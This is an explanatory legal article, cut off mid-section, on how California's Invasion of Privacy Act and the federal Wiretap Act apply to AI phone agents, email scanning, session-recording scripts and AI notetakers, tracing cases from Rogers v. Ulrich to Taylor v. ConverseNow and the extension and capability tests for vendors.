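# Wiretapping and Eavesdropping Laws Applied to AI Systems That Read Communications

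## What wiretap laws forbid and how AI services get access to conversations

American wiretap laws forbid outsiders from listening in on other people's communications, and some also forbid participants from recording in secret. Most wiretap lawsuits over AI rely on two laws: the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA) and the federal Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986 through the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA). Legislators originally wrote both laws with telephone taps and hidden microphones in mind. By 2013 plaintiffs were using them against software that scans email, and since about 2020 they have also used them against software that records website visits, answers phone calls or takes notes in meetings.

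Eliza Taylor, who lives in Oakland, California, called a Domino's in the town of Delano. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's and she gave it her order, name, address and credit card number. Her complaint, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized it in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), alleges that the voice was an AI assistant run by a different company, ConverseNow, that ConverseNow redirected the call to its own servers and recorded it, and that nobody told her.

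A stranger who clipped a wire to that phone line would be a wiretapper, but a Domino's employee who picked up the phone would not. Someone taking part in a communication is a party to it, and a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. An outsider is a third party and may be liable for listening in. ConverseNow is harder to place because Domino's had hired it and its software spoke with the callers. It is the vendor, the company that supplies the software, and Domino's is the deployer, the business that chose to use it. Judges have split over whether a vendor is a third party or shares the deployer's place in the conversation. Under the extension test, the vendor is only the deployer's tool unless it actually uses the communication for its own purposes. Under the capability test, being able to use it that way is enough to make the vendor a third party.

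That dispute matters only if the facts also fit the words of a statute, and the words are old and rather particular.

### The California Invasion of Privacy Act

Section 631 of the California Penal Code packs four offenses into one very long sentence:

- intentionally tapping a telegraph or telephone line, or making any unauthorized connection with one (the tapping clause);
- reading, or trying to read or learn, the contents or meaning of a communication while it is in transit, or while someone in California is sending or receiving it, without the consent of all parties or in any unauthorized manner (the reading clause);
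- using or passing on information obtained in either of those ways (the use clause);
- aiding, employing or conspiring with someone who does any of these things (the aiding clause).

Cases about software rely mostly on the reading clause. *SB 690* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill to narrow CIPA, reports that courts have tended to confine the tapping clause to telephones. According to the analysis, the reading clause also applies to the internet because it covers "any message, report, or communication".

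The terms "in transit" and "contents" in the reading clause repeatedly cause trouble. A company that opens a stored recording the next morning has not read it in transit. "Contents" means the substance of a message as opposed to data about it. The Assembly committee treats search terms as contents but excludes contact details and location. Web addresses can also be contents if they are descriptive enough. In a case about hospital websites, a judge counted addresses that contained words like "colitis" because they revealed what the patient was reading about. A separate section of CIPA, 638.51, covers devices that record only routing data, and lawyers Nelson and Paulding (2026) remark in *One Claim Down* that its wording describes nearly every cookie and analytics tag on the internet.

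The aiding clause lets plaintiffs sue the deployer. A pizza chain cannot eavesdrop on its own phone line, but a plaintiff can sue it for employing a company that does. The use clause applies only if the tapping or reading clause has been violated first. The clauses also require intent. The tapping clause requires that the defendant act "intentionally" and the reading clause "willfully", which courts take to mean deliberately and not by accident or mistake. A vendor that designs a product to handle calls will struggle to argue that it captured them by accident. That argument is stronger when a gadget starts recording because it misheard a word.

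Section 632 of the California Penal Code makes it an offense to use an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties, whether they are on the phone or in the same room. A participant who secretly records can violate this section, so a vendor could still be liable even if a court treats it and the deployer as the same party to the conversation. The section applies only to confidential communications, which the California Supreme Court has read to mean any conversation in which a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording. Judges generally presume that people have no such expectation about what they type online, since email and chat leave a written record. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption, for instance by showing that the company promised privacy.

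Section 632.7, whose text FindLaw reproduces, drops the confidentiality requirement for calls that involve a cellular or cordless phone. Anyone who "intercepts or receives and intentionally records" such a call needs the consent of everyone on it. It was unclear for a while whether this rule bound the people on the call or only outsiders, until the California Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* that it binds both. The lender in that case had recorded a call on a cordless phone, and the only warning was a beep three seconds in, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications*. As the law firm Severson summarizes the decision, the court read "without the consent" as referring to the recording, so agreeing to talk does not count as consent to be recorded. The section covers only listed pairs of devices, all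 of them telephones, so it does not obviously protect someone typing into a website on a laptop.

Violating any of the three sections is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 for a first offense and possible imprisonment. Most court cases, though, are brought under section 637.2, which lets an injured person sue.

### The federal Wiretap Act

Federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, defines "intercept" as acquiring the contents of a wire, oral or electronic communication with a device. The 1968 text covered only "aural" acquisition, meaning by ear. In 1986 Congress added "or other", which is why software that reads typed text can count. The same amendments narrowed "contents", which had included the parties' identities and the existence of the communication, to information about the communication's "substance, purport, or meaning".

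The definition doesn't mention timing, but courts have added a timing requirement. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that interception means acquiring a communication while it is being transmitted. The U.S. Department of Justice takes the same position in *Definition—"Intercept"*, an archived manual for prosecutors. Judges often use these federal rulings to interpret "in transit" in CIPA.

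Federal law differs most from California law on consent. Under the one-party consent rule in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a private person may intercept a communication if that person is a party to it or if one of the parties agreed beforehand. Domino's had agreed to ConverseNow's service, so a federal claim over the pizza call would have had to overcome that agreement. Taylor sued only under CIPA.

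Under the crime-tort exception, one-party consent gives no protection if someone intercepts a communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act" (a tort is a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). The main dispute is whether the interception can itself be that act. The Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce (2025), in a brief supporting the business side, argued that it cannot, and that Congress was thinking of blackmail and espionage. The statute's wording favors the first argument, since "for the purpose of" suggests some further act that the interception serves. Otherwise, any recording that broke a state's stricter consent rule would automatically violate federal law too, and one-party consent would mean little in those states. The exception is harder to apply when a hospital lets an advertising company's code collect what patients type. Disclosing that information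 may well break a medical-privacy law, and the disclosure is distinct from the interception, but the hospital presumably wanted better advertising and had no wish to commit a tort.

Communications providers get further protection from the definition of a "device", which an interception requires. The definition excludes telephone or telegraph equipment that a provider of communication services uses "in the ordinary course of its business", so using that equipment does not count as interception. A phone company testing line quality clearly falls within this ordinary-course exception. The exception also protects subscribers, such as a firm with an extension phone, when they use the equipment in the ordinary course of their own business. A separate provision allows a provider's staff to intercept communications where that is a necessary incident of running the service or protecting the provider's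 property. It is much less clear how far these protections cover a company that reads messages to train a model or select advertisements, because the statute has no express rule on this.

### Which states require everyone's consent

Federal law sets a minimum, and states may be stricter. California requires all-party consent, meaning every participant must agree. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide* lists about 11 states that mainly follow this rule: California, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan (at least when the person recording is not part of the conversation), Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Connecticut and Nevada require everyone's consent for phone calls but not for in-person conversations, while Oregon and Missouri require it in person but not by phone. Because of such mixed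 rules, lists differ. The law firm Kilpatrick (2024) counts 13 states, adding Connecticut, Nevada and Oregon and leaving out Michigan.

People can consent to being recorded without signing anything. Those who hear that a call is being recorded and keep talking have generally consented, which is why customer service calls often open with an announcement. For calls across state lines, the Reporters Committee advises assuming that the stricter law applies, because courts disagree about whether to apply the law where the person recording is or where the person being recorded is. A vendor with customers across the country usually cannot tell in advance where a caller is, so in practice California's rule is close to a national one.

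### What a violation costs

Section 637.2 entitles a plaintiff to $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, even if the plaintiff suffered no actual damages. This wording comes from *SB 690* (2026) on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, which shows the section as amended on September 30, 2026. The amendment removed private suits over website routing data but did not change the amounts. The words "per violation" are fairly recent. The California Penal Code's *Section 637.2* (2015) listed $5,000 without them.

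Under federal law, a court may award either the plaintiff's actual damages plus the violator's profits or a statutory sum, whichever is greater. The U.S. Code sets the statutory sum at $100 per day of violation or $10,000, whichever is greater, so the daily rate matters only for violations longer than 100 days. Because the statute uses the word "may", a judge can also award nothing.

Suppose that an AI phone agent handles 10,000 calls from Californians, and that a court finds each one a violation of CIPA:

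10,000 calls × $5,000 = $50,000,000

A federal court can award a caller the $10,000 lump sum even if the caller lost no money. If it awarded that sum to each of 10,000 callers, the total would be $100 million. Ten thousand calls is not many for ConverseNow, which on its website reported "millions of live conversations each month" across 43 states.

This arithmetic explains why a single product feature attracts class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. One caller's $5,000 will not pay for years of litigation against a software company. But the feature works the same way on every call, so a lawyer who can prove one caller's case has proved much of the case for all of them. Claims can multiply even faster on websites. In *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026), which discusses suits over routing data, the law firm Goodwin notes that plaintiffs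 sometimes counted each visit or page view as a separate violation, and that the potential damages pushed companies to settle even weak claims.

The $5,000 statutory sum works mainly as a threat, since class members receive far less. A business coalition called the Alliance for Legal Fairness told the Assembly committee that in 64 class actions over healthcare websites, lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million a case, while each class member received an average of $17.67. The coalition was lobbying to narrow CIPA and chose its figures accordingly, but the gap between $5,000 and $17.67 is too wide for selection alone to explain.

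### Five routes to a conversation

Whether a vendor has intercepted anything depends on how the words reach it, and when. AI services use five main routes.

The simplest way to give an AI vendor access to a call is to route it through the vendor's servers. When a customer calls a shop, for example, the shop's phone system passes the call to the vendor's software, which answers. The vendor hears the customer's words as they are spoken, and the shop learns the result only afterwards, as an order on a screen. In a common variant, a human employee talks to the customer while the vendor's software listens, transcribes and may suggest replies. Plaintiffs seldom have trouble showing that the vendor heard the call while it was in progress. The vendor's best argument is that the caller was talking to its software, so it was not an eavesdropper.

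On a website, the vendor usually gets access through code in the page. The deployer pastes in a few lines that the vendor supplies, and the visitor's browser runs them. Such scripts can log keystrokes, mouse movements and the text in forms, and relay them to the vendor's servers in real time. Session-recording tools do this so that the site's owner can replay the visit later, and chat windows do it to carry the conversation. The browser is in effect sending two streams, one to the site and one to the vendor. If a script logs keystrokes, the vendor can receive words that the visitor typed but deleted before pressing send. In the suit over hospital websites, the plaintiffs alleged that log-in details went to Meta before they went to the hospital's patient portal. Plaintiffs stress this order because it bears on whether a communication was intercepted "in transit". They have a weaker case if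 the script stores the text and forwards it a minute later, even though the visitor's privacy is no better protected.

Meeting software gives AI services a third way to access conversations. An AI notetaker can join a video call as a bot listed by name among the attendees, and the meeting platform sends it the same live audio as everyone else. The vendor holds the recording and the transcript. One attendee has an account and has accepted the vendor's terms, but the others may not have accepted any, and they are the ones who sue. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) describes a pending case against the notetaking company Otter.ai, in which the plaintiffs are attendees without accounts who say that the software joined their meetings unannounced.

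Software can also record a conversation without a bot in the meeting. A program on one participant's laptop can record both the microphone input and the sound from the speakers. A phone on a doctor's desk can record a whole appointment, and a smart speaker can pick up conversation in a kitchen. Nobody else sees a sign of the recording unless the user mentions it. Some programs stream the audio to the vendor as people speak, some upload a file when the conversation ends, and some transcribe on the device and send the vendor only text, or nothing. These differences could decide a case under the reading clause of section 631. They matter less under section 632, which prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

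In the last route, a company that already carries the messages, such as an email or chat provider, adds an AI feature that summarizes a thread, drafts a reply or searches the mailbox. No new company gains access to the messages, but the provider's software now analyzes their meaning, either when a message arrives or later, when the user opens it or asks for a summary. Processing a message on arrival looks much more like interception than summarizing a stored mailbox a week later. The provider can also invoke the ordinary-course exception, which a vendor of website scripts would find harder to claim. The user who switched the feature on has presumably consented, but an all-party rule also requires consent from the person who wrote to that user, who has not given it.

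### What an early ruling decides

Most published rulings in this field decide motions to dismiss, and it is easy to read too much into them. In such a motion, the defendant asks the judge to throw out the case before either side hands over any evidence. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint, but not its bare conclusions, are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, and considers whether they add up to a claim that is "plausible on its face". In federal court, the plaintiff must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury, so a case can fail without one even though CIPA itself does not require actual damages.

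In August 2025, the Northern District court refused to dismiss Taylor's suit because her account, if true, would describe a violation. The court did not find that ConverseNow had wiretapped anyone. Much of Taylor's account came from ConverseNow's website and privacy policy. This is typical, because a plaintiff cannot see a vendor's servers at this stage but can quote its marketing, including any claims about how much its system learns from every conversation.

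A dismissal is often not final, because judges usually let the plaintiff try again with more detail. In a suit over Salesforce's chat software, a judge dismissed the complaint in 2023 but let it proceed in 2024, after the plaintiffs added allegations about how the company used chats to train its AI models. One district judge's ruling also doesn't bind another, so two judges in the same courthouse can apply different tests until a higher court settles the question.

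If the case survives, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, and the judge decides whether it may proceed as a class action. Either side can then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. If neither side wins that ruling, the case goes to trial. Many defendants settle before trial, so much of the law in this area rests on facts that were never proved.

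The Assembly committee recounts two cases over Meta's software that went further. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), the plaintiff sued a treatment provider whose website sent information to Meta. Once the evidence was in, neither side disputed that Meta had not read the plaintiff's communications in transit or tried to, and the judge ruled for the provider under section 631. The other case concerned Flo, a period-tracking app that had promised its users confidentiality. A jury heard it under section 632, which doesn't require that anyone read the words in transit, and found that Meta had eavesdropped.

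## 1967 to 2018: From tape recorders to software that scans email

The dispute over AI vendors goes back to two California decisions about telephone calls. In one, a man taped a call he was on, and in the other, a woman listened on an extension phone at one caller's request.

### The tape recorder and the extension phone

In early 1973 Harold Rogers, a candidate for the San Jose City Council, wanted to hold a meeting in the council chambers for free. His group qualified under a policy the city had just changed, but Robert Ulrich, the city's public information officer, phoned to tell him that it apparently did not. Rogers grew angry and threatened to have Ulrich fired, so Ulrich plugged in a tape recorder and recorded the rest of the call without telling him. He later played part of the tape to the vice mayor. Rogers sued under section 631, and the California Court of Appeal ruled against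 him in *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975).

On the reading clause, the court reasoned that a participant who records a call transcribes the message as it arrives and does not catch it in transit. This is rather weak, because section 631 also covers messages that someone in California is receiving. The court argued more convincingly that the legislature was worried about eavesdropping, which the judges' dictionary defined as listening secretly to what is said in private. A caller always knows that the person on the other end is listening, so only a third party can listen in secret. In *Warden v. Kahn* (1979), the Court of Appeal repeated that section 631 applies only to third parties, but warned that section 632 "is a different matter". Rogers had tried to switch to section 632 just before his trial, but the judge refused to let him.

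The second case arose from a divorce. Richard Ribas's former wife went to Joan Clark's place of business, asked to use the phone to call him, and had Clark listen on an extension. During the call, Ribas described a heated conversation he had just had with his former wife's lawyer. Clark later testified at an arbitration hearing that she had heard him admit to keeping his wife from getting a lawyer during the divorce. Although Ribas won the arbitration, he sued Clark.

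In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the Supreme Court of California allowed the suit to continue. One party had invited Clark to listen, but section 631 requires the consent of all parties, and Ribas had not given his. The court accepted that anyone who confides in another person risks having the story repeated. It distinguished that risk from live transmission to "an unannounced second auditor, whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device", because the speaker then loses control over who hears the words firsthand. The court also thought the legislature probably wanted to stop a boss from evading the ban on secret taping by having a secretary listen on an extension and transcribe the call.

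A vendor will prefer *Rogers*. If Ulrich could tape his own call without violating section 631, a pizza chain should be able to do the same, and it seems odd for the answer to change because the recorder is now software on a rented server. This argument treats the vendor as equivalent to a tape recorder. A plaintiff will prefer *Ribas*, because Clark also listened at one party's request, on that party's side of the line, and could still be liable. A vendor is a separate company with its own staff and interests, so it looks more like Clark than like Ulrich's tape recorder.

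The words "mechanical device" in *Ribas* do not bring a party's own recorder within section 631. The court was discussing CIPA as a whole, including its limits on secret recording by participants, and it endorsed *Rogers* in a footnote.

*Ribas* leaves open why Clark counted as an outsider. Supporters of the capability test can point out that she was able to repeat what she heard, which a tape recorder cannot do on its own initiative, while supporters of the extension test can point out that she did repeat it. The court's treatment of damages somewhat favors the capability test. Ribas could not recover for any harm from Clark's testimony, because the law protects witnesses from such claims. He could still seek the statutory award, then $3,000, because the right to it arose when Clark violated the law by listening, regardless of what she did with the information later.

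### Why the timing matters

The courts did not have to define "in transit" precisely in either telephone case, because Ulrich and Clark both acted during the calls. Email and websites made it harder to tell whether a message was still in transit, since it may sit on several computers before anyone opens it.

The leading federal decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines, Inc.* (2002). Robert Konop, a pilot, criticized his employer on his password-protected website, whose terms barred management from using it. An airline vice president logged in under the names of two pilots, with their permission, and by Konop's count used one of the names more than twenty times. Konop argued that this was an interception under the Wiretap Act.

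The judges first agreed with him. In January 2001, they reasoned that a stored communication "is no more or less private" than one in transmission, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Unpermitted access web site falls under federal wiretapping law*. They withdrew that opinion in August and reversed themselves a year later, holding that the Wiretap Act covers an electronic communication only if someone acquires it during transmission.

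The new opinion relied on the history and structure of the statutes. Before 1986, courts had taken "intercept" to mean acquiring a communication while it was being transmitted. When Congress added electronic communications that year, it mentioned storage in the definition of wire communications (essentially voice calls) but not in the definition of electronic ones. In a 1994 Texas case, a court had already concluded from this difference that the Secret Service did not intercept unread email when it seized the bulletin-board computer that held it. In October 2001 Congress removed storage from the wire definition too, and the Ninth Circuit took this as approval of the narrow meaning. A separate law, the Stored Communications Act, also lets the government obtain stored messages under easier conditions than a wiretap order, which would make little sense if taking a stored message were a wiretap.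 The judges revived Konop's claim under the Stored Communications Act.

Judge Reinhardt dissented on this point and raised a good objection. An email spends almost no time on the wire, so nearly anyone who captures one copies it from a computer along the route or at the destination. The statute's definition of storage includes temporary copies made during transmission. Read strictly, the majority's rule would therefore leave almost no email protected by the ban on interception. The majority conceded that this argument was "not without appeal" but replied that Congress knew email was stored along the way and chose to give it less protection.

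### Four suits over scanned messages

The first big test of these rules on software that reads messages for meaning was a group of seven suits against Google, the earliest filed in Texas in November 2010. In the Northern District of California's *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013), the plaintiffs alleged that Google's software read emails to and from Gmail users while the messages were in transit, at first to choose advertisements. Later, they said, Google added a separate process that built profiles of users and also read the mail of people who saw no advertisements, such as students with university accounts. Both processes were separate from the spam filter and the virus scanner. Many of the plaintiffs had never used Gmail but had written to someone who did.

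Google argued that everyone had consented. Judge Lucy Koh reviewed its terms of service almost clause by clause and was not persuaded. One clause reserved a right to "pre-screen" and filter content, but it appeared beside a passage about sexual material, so users who accepted it had agreed at most to screening for such material. Another said advertisements "may be" targeted to information stored on the service. That told users only that Google was able to do this, and the suit concerned messages in transit, not stored information. The privacy policy mentioned users' communications *to Google*, so a reader could conclude that Google left users' emails to each other alone.

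Google had to argue that people without Gmail accounts had consented because anyone who sends an email knows that computers will process it. Koh answered that consent of this kind "would eviscerate the rule against interception". The cases Google cited showed only that a sender accepts that the recipient will keep a copy.

Koh also had to decide whether a 1967 law covered email, a question no California appellate court had ruled on. Google argued that the words "telegraph or telephone" in the tapping clause also limited the reading clause. Koh disagreed because the legislature had not repeated the words there, and she noted that in 1899 the state's supreme court had read "telegraph" to include the telephone. The claim under section 632 failed because the recipient of an email has a copy and can forward it to anyone. This is compatible with her ruling on consent, since confidentiality depends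 on what the recipient is likely to do with a message, while consent depends on whether the sender agreed to let the outsider read it.

The plaintiffs won most of that ruling, but in March 2014 Koh declined to certify a class because the court would have to examine each person's consent separately, based on what that person had read and knew. By July the individual plaintiffs had dropped their claims for good, and no court ever decided whether Google's scanning was legal.

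Yahoo faced a similar suit, brought only for people who did not use Yahoo Mail. According to Inside Privacy's *Court Grants in Part and Denies in Part Yahoo's Motion to Dismiss* (2014), they alleged that Yahoo scanned, analyzed and stored the contents of their emails with Yahoo users. Koh dismissed the federal wiretap claim because federal law requires only one party's consent, and Yahoo, unlike Google, had clearly disclosed in its terms that it scanned users' mail. The California claim survived because state law requires every party's consent, and the plaintiffs had not given theirs. The case settled in 2016 with no payment to class members, but Yahoo agreed to analyze emails for advertising only after they reached the user's mailbox.

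The plaintiffs in *Campbell v. Facebook* alleged that when a private message contained a web link, Facebook's software picked out the link while the message was in transit, counted it as a "like" for the linked page, and used it to profile the sender. In December 2014 Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the same federal court let the claims under the Wiretap Act and section 631 proceed. Facebook settled in 2017, again without payments to the class. It had already stopped the practices, and it agreed to add a short explanation to its help pages. The Ninth Circuit upheld the settlement in 2020.

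Daniel Matera, who had never had a Gmail account, revived the case against Google in September 2015. According to the Northern District of California's *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016), his complaint alleged that components called Content Onebox and Changeling extracted the meaning of emails during transmission, and that a process called Nemo determined how best to make money from the result. Koh put the case on hold until the U.S. Supreme Court had decided *Spokeo v. Robins*, which held that a statutory violation does not by itself give a plaintiff standing. She then refused to dismiss the wiretap claims on their merits. In a second *Matera v. Google Inc* order (2016), she accepted only some of the standing arguments in the same motion.

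Google settled, but Koh rejected the first agreement in 2017, partly because its notice did not clearly tell class members what Google had been doing. She approved a revised agreement in February 2018. Google promised not to process emails for advertising before users could open them. It had already announced that it would stop using Gmail messages to personalize advertisements at all.

The Yahoo and Google settlements followed the logic of *Konop*. A program that scans an email for advertising just after delivery collects the same information as it would have just before, and the sender is no better off, but the company has a much stronger argument that it intercepted nothing. Any company that designs a product around the words "in transit" has the same incentive to scan messages after delivery. *Thele v. Google*, a suit filed in 2025 over AI features in Gmail, involves a mailbox where most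 of the messages have already been delivered.

### Two readings of the ordinary-course exception

Google's main defense under the Wiretap Act was the ordinary-course exception. It argued that its equipment was not a "device" because it provided communication services and scanning mail was part of its business. Two judges of the same court split on this argument within three months, and JD Supra's *A House Divided* described their rulings as reaching opposite results on very similar claims.

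The broad reading comes from Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal's 2013 decision in *In re Google, Inc. Privacy Policy Litigation*, in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs objected that Google had begun to merge its data on each person from Gmail, YouTube, Maps and other services into one profile. Grewal dismissed the case. He reasoned that Congress had used the word "business", which covers more than delivering messages, and that "ordinary course" suggested Congress meant to protect a provider's customary and routine practices.

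Under Koh's narrow reading, the exception applies only if the interception helps transmit the communication or is incidental to transmitting it. There must be "some nexus" between the need to intercept and the provider's ability to supply the service. Hamilton adopted the same requirement in the Facebook case, adding that a provider cannot call a practice ordinary merely because it earns money.

Koh reasoned that the word "ordinary" must exclude some of what a company does in the course of business. The exception also refers to a provider's use of equipment in "its" business, which she took to mean the business of providing communications. If any business purpose were enough, she reasoned, Congress would hardly have needed the separate "necessary incident" rule for a provider's staff. Older cases about employers who listened to staff calls supported her reading. In one, a supervisor could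 listen only long enough to learn that a call was personal, even though the employee was discussing a job interview elsewhere, which naturally interested the company.

Both sides cited two appeals court decisions about internet providers as support. In *Kirch v. Embarq*, a provider let an advertising company called NebuAd attach a device to its network and track what customers looked at. The provider was not liable because it saw no more than it always saw in carrying the traffic. NebuAd had settled, so the court never ruled on its conduct, and Koh thought Google resembled NebuAd more than the provider. In *Hall v. EarthLink*, a provider kept receiving email for an account it had closed. It could not bounce the messages back, so receiving them was part of running the system. Neither court said outright that advertising falls outside the exception, but the decisions fit the narrow reading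 better because both courts looked at what the provider's basic service required.

In *Matera*, Google argued that it met Koh's own test because advertising pays for Gmail, so scanning for advertising is connected to providing Gmail. Koh pointed out that Google had stopped scanning school accounts for advertising in April 2014, and those accounts still worked. Google's argument would also justify any profitable use of people's messages, because any such use helps to fund the service.

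The narrow reading also poses a difficulty, because courts must decide what the service includes. Google warned in 2013 that this reading would endanger spam filters and email search. Koh replied that some such features may be instrumental to email and that a provider can ask for consent to the rest. That works well enough for spam filters, since spam can make a mailbox unusable. The answer is less clear for a feature that drafts replies, because people used email without one for decades but a provider may now sell it as the main purpose of the product. The same problem arises with phone services that include AI analysis of calls, as in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a suit over calls to dental offices.

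Koh also rejected the defense in 2013 because the plaintiffs alleged that Google's privacy policy listed the information it collected but omitted the contents of emails. She held that a company that breaks its own rules is not acting in the ordinary course of its business. A vendor can therefore lose the exception because of a carelessly drafted privacy policy, even if its engineers do nothing unusual.

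### Can a machine intercept a message?

In all four suits, the alleged reader was a program. One might think a message isn't intercepted until a person can look at it, since spam filters also scan everyone's mail and few people feel spied on by them.

In *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?* (2012), the legal scholar Bruce Boyden defended roughly this position. He argued from the federal law's history, purpose and judicial interpretation that interception requires "at least the potential for human awareness of the contents". He accepted that automated processing can cause harm, but argued that it is not a privacy harm under most theories of privacy and that other laws are better suited to address it.

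The word "potential" means that a burglar who hides a tape recorder in someone's phone has intercepted the calls even before he plays the tape. A filter that checks a message and keeps nothing has not intercepted it. The Senate's report on the 1986 amendments, which Koh quoted in both Google cases, gives this reading some support. It says that providers may have to monitor a stream of transmissions to route them, and that these functions "do not involve humans listening in on voice conversations" and are therefore not prohibited. But the senators were describing monitoring that may be necessary to provide the service, and Koh relied on that part. The passage is hard to apply to software that reads mail to sell advertising.

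Boyden's test is hard to apply to a modern provider. Google keeps its users' mail on its own servers, so there is nearly always some potential for an employee to read it, and the result might depend on who holds the passwords. The test is even harder to apply to profiles. If software reads an email about an illness and files the sender under that illness, no person has seen the email, but the company now has a record of its meaning that it can use. A phone agent like ConverseNow's can understand an order and act on it with nobody listening. Under this test, a vendor that replaced its staff with software and deleted the audio would become less of an eavesdropper, even though the same company would still receive the caller's words.

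In *When Robot Eyes Are Watching You*, a paper presented in 2014, Kevin Bankston and Amie Stepanovich took the opposite view, arguing that a robot reading your email is just as bad as a human reading it, and may be worse. One reason it could be worse is scale. No company could employ enough people to read every message that passes through Gmail, but a program can do it cheaply and keep what it finds indefinitely.

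The idea that machines do not count as an audience can also favor the user. Under the third-party doctrine in American constitutional law, people can lose protection against government searches of information they have given to someone else. *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* points out that online services generally process such information by machine, without any human seeing it, and asks whether that is enough to remove the protection. If a mail server does not count as "someone else", its users have not disclosed their email to a third party by sending it through the server. In 2007 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court similarly distinguished a computer scanning email for viruses from a person reading it, which helped a suspect whose email the government had obtained. The full court vacated the decision the next year on other grounds. Someone who accepts the idea for government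 searches should probably accept it for advertising too, which would protect email from the police but leave it open to scanning by advertisers.

The courts in the scanning cases neither adopted nor squarely rejected Boyden's test. Google argued in 2013 that it had used no "device" and that everyone had consented. It did not rest its defense on the absence of a human reader. Koh and Hamilton let claims proceed in which software did all the reading. Those rulings are hard to reconcile with a rule that only people can intercept, and the phrase "mechanical device" in *Ribas* suggests that California's judges would not be receptive to such a rule. In *Matera*, Google asked for an immediate appeal on whether its "automated scanning" fell within the ordinary-course exception. Koh refused, partly because the answer depended on how the scanning worked, which nobody had yet established. The case settled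 before the Ninth Circuit could consider the question.

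## 2017 to 2026: Session-recording tools and the two tests for software vendors

Unlike Google and Yahoo, which scanned messages they were already delivering, a session-recording vendor delivers nothing for the visitor. A website's owner adds the vendor's code to see how people use the site, and most visitors never learn the vendor's name. The vendor would struggle to claim the ordinary-course exception, so it usually argues that it is not a third party.

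### What the tools record

The vendor's script runs in the visitor's browser and sets up "event listeners", pieces of code that log clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes. Many tools also copy what the page displays and record later changes, such as an error message. The script sends this material to the vendor's server while the visitor is still typing. The software uses the stored list of events to build a replay for the site's owner. The replay looks like a film of the visitor's screen, but it is a reconstruction, which later mattered in court.

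*No boundaries*, a 2017 study by the Princeton researchers Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, measured how common session-recording tools were. Their automated browser visited the homepage and five other pages of each of the top 50,000 websites on the Alexa ranking. The researchers planted a unique value in each page and checked whether it appeared, even in encoded form, in the data the page sent to outside companies. If a company received a lot of data but the value did not appear, they revisited the page with 200 kilobytes of data added and looked for a matching jump in what the company received. They found tools from seven vendors on 482 sites, about 1% of the total. The true figure was probably higher, because many vendors let sites record only a sample of visits, and the browser's visits may not have been included.

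The team also installed the scripts of six of these vendors on test pages to see what they left out. All six tried to skip passwords but recognized only standard password fields, and some mobile login boxes use ordinary text fields. Two vendors masked everything a visitor typed. Others skipped particular fields, which worked only if the site had built its forms as the vendor expected. On the website of the clothing store Bonobos, the vendor FullStory received a customer's full card number and security code as the customer typed them. None of the vendors automatically removed private information that a page displayed.

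Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, had used manual redaction extensively, but its pages still sent FullStory the name of the drug when a patient requested a prescription. Walgreens had hidden the patient's name on that page but not on an earlier one, so anyone with the recording could link the patient to the drug. Walgreens and Bonobos said after the study that they would stop using session-recording scripts, according to Vice.

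Site owners often did not know what data they were sending. Princeton CITP's *Website operators are in the dark about privacy violations by third-party scripts* (2018) describes how two researchers in San Diego read the study and noticed FullStory's script on Gradescope, which they used for grading. The script was sending students' names, grades and instructors' comments to FullStory. Princeton's information security course was among those affected.

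The vendor may not want this information either. FullStory asked customers in its terms not to send it health data, but it received prescription information anyway. A vendor can therefore hold a stranger's medical details without seeking or looking at them, and judges disagree about whether such a vendor is a third party.

### Graham and the extension test

In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a visitor to the weight-loss company Noom's website sued over FullStory's tool. The Northern District court held that FullStory had acted as a recording tool for Noom, because the plaintiff had not alleged that FullStory "intercepted and used the data itself". In *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.* (2025), Judge Charles Breyer contrasted this with a 2019 case in which code on a retailer's website allegedly redirected visitors' communications to a marketing company. The marketing company could not claim to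 be the retailer's tape recorder because it could allegedly use the data for its own ends.

Supporters of the extension test start from *Rogers*, the 1975 decision that let a man tape his own call. They argue that Noom could lawfully have recorded its visitors with its own software, and that visitors were no worse off when Noom rented FullStory's software instead, provided that FullStory only stored the data and played it back to Noom.

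The statute gives this argument limited support, since section 631 contains no exemption for parties or their tools. Courts inferred the exemption for parties, and *Graham* extended it to a separate company. The plaintiff in *Thomas v. Papa John's*, another suit over FullStory's tool, objected to this extension on appeal. *Appellate Guidance Needed On California Chatbot Litigation* (Stiehl, Canter and Ferver, 2025) summarizes her argument that it turns California's all-party consent rule into one-party consent, because a website could bring in any company as its tool regardless of whether the visitor consents.

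### Javier and the capability test

The rival test came from *Javier v. Assurance IQ*. Florentino Javier filled in an online insurance questionnaire while ActiveProspect's software recorded him, and he agreed to a privacy policy only at the end. The trial court treated this as consent to the recording. In May 2022 the Ninth Circuit reversed, because section 631 requires consent before the interception begins.

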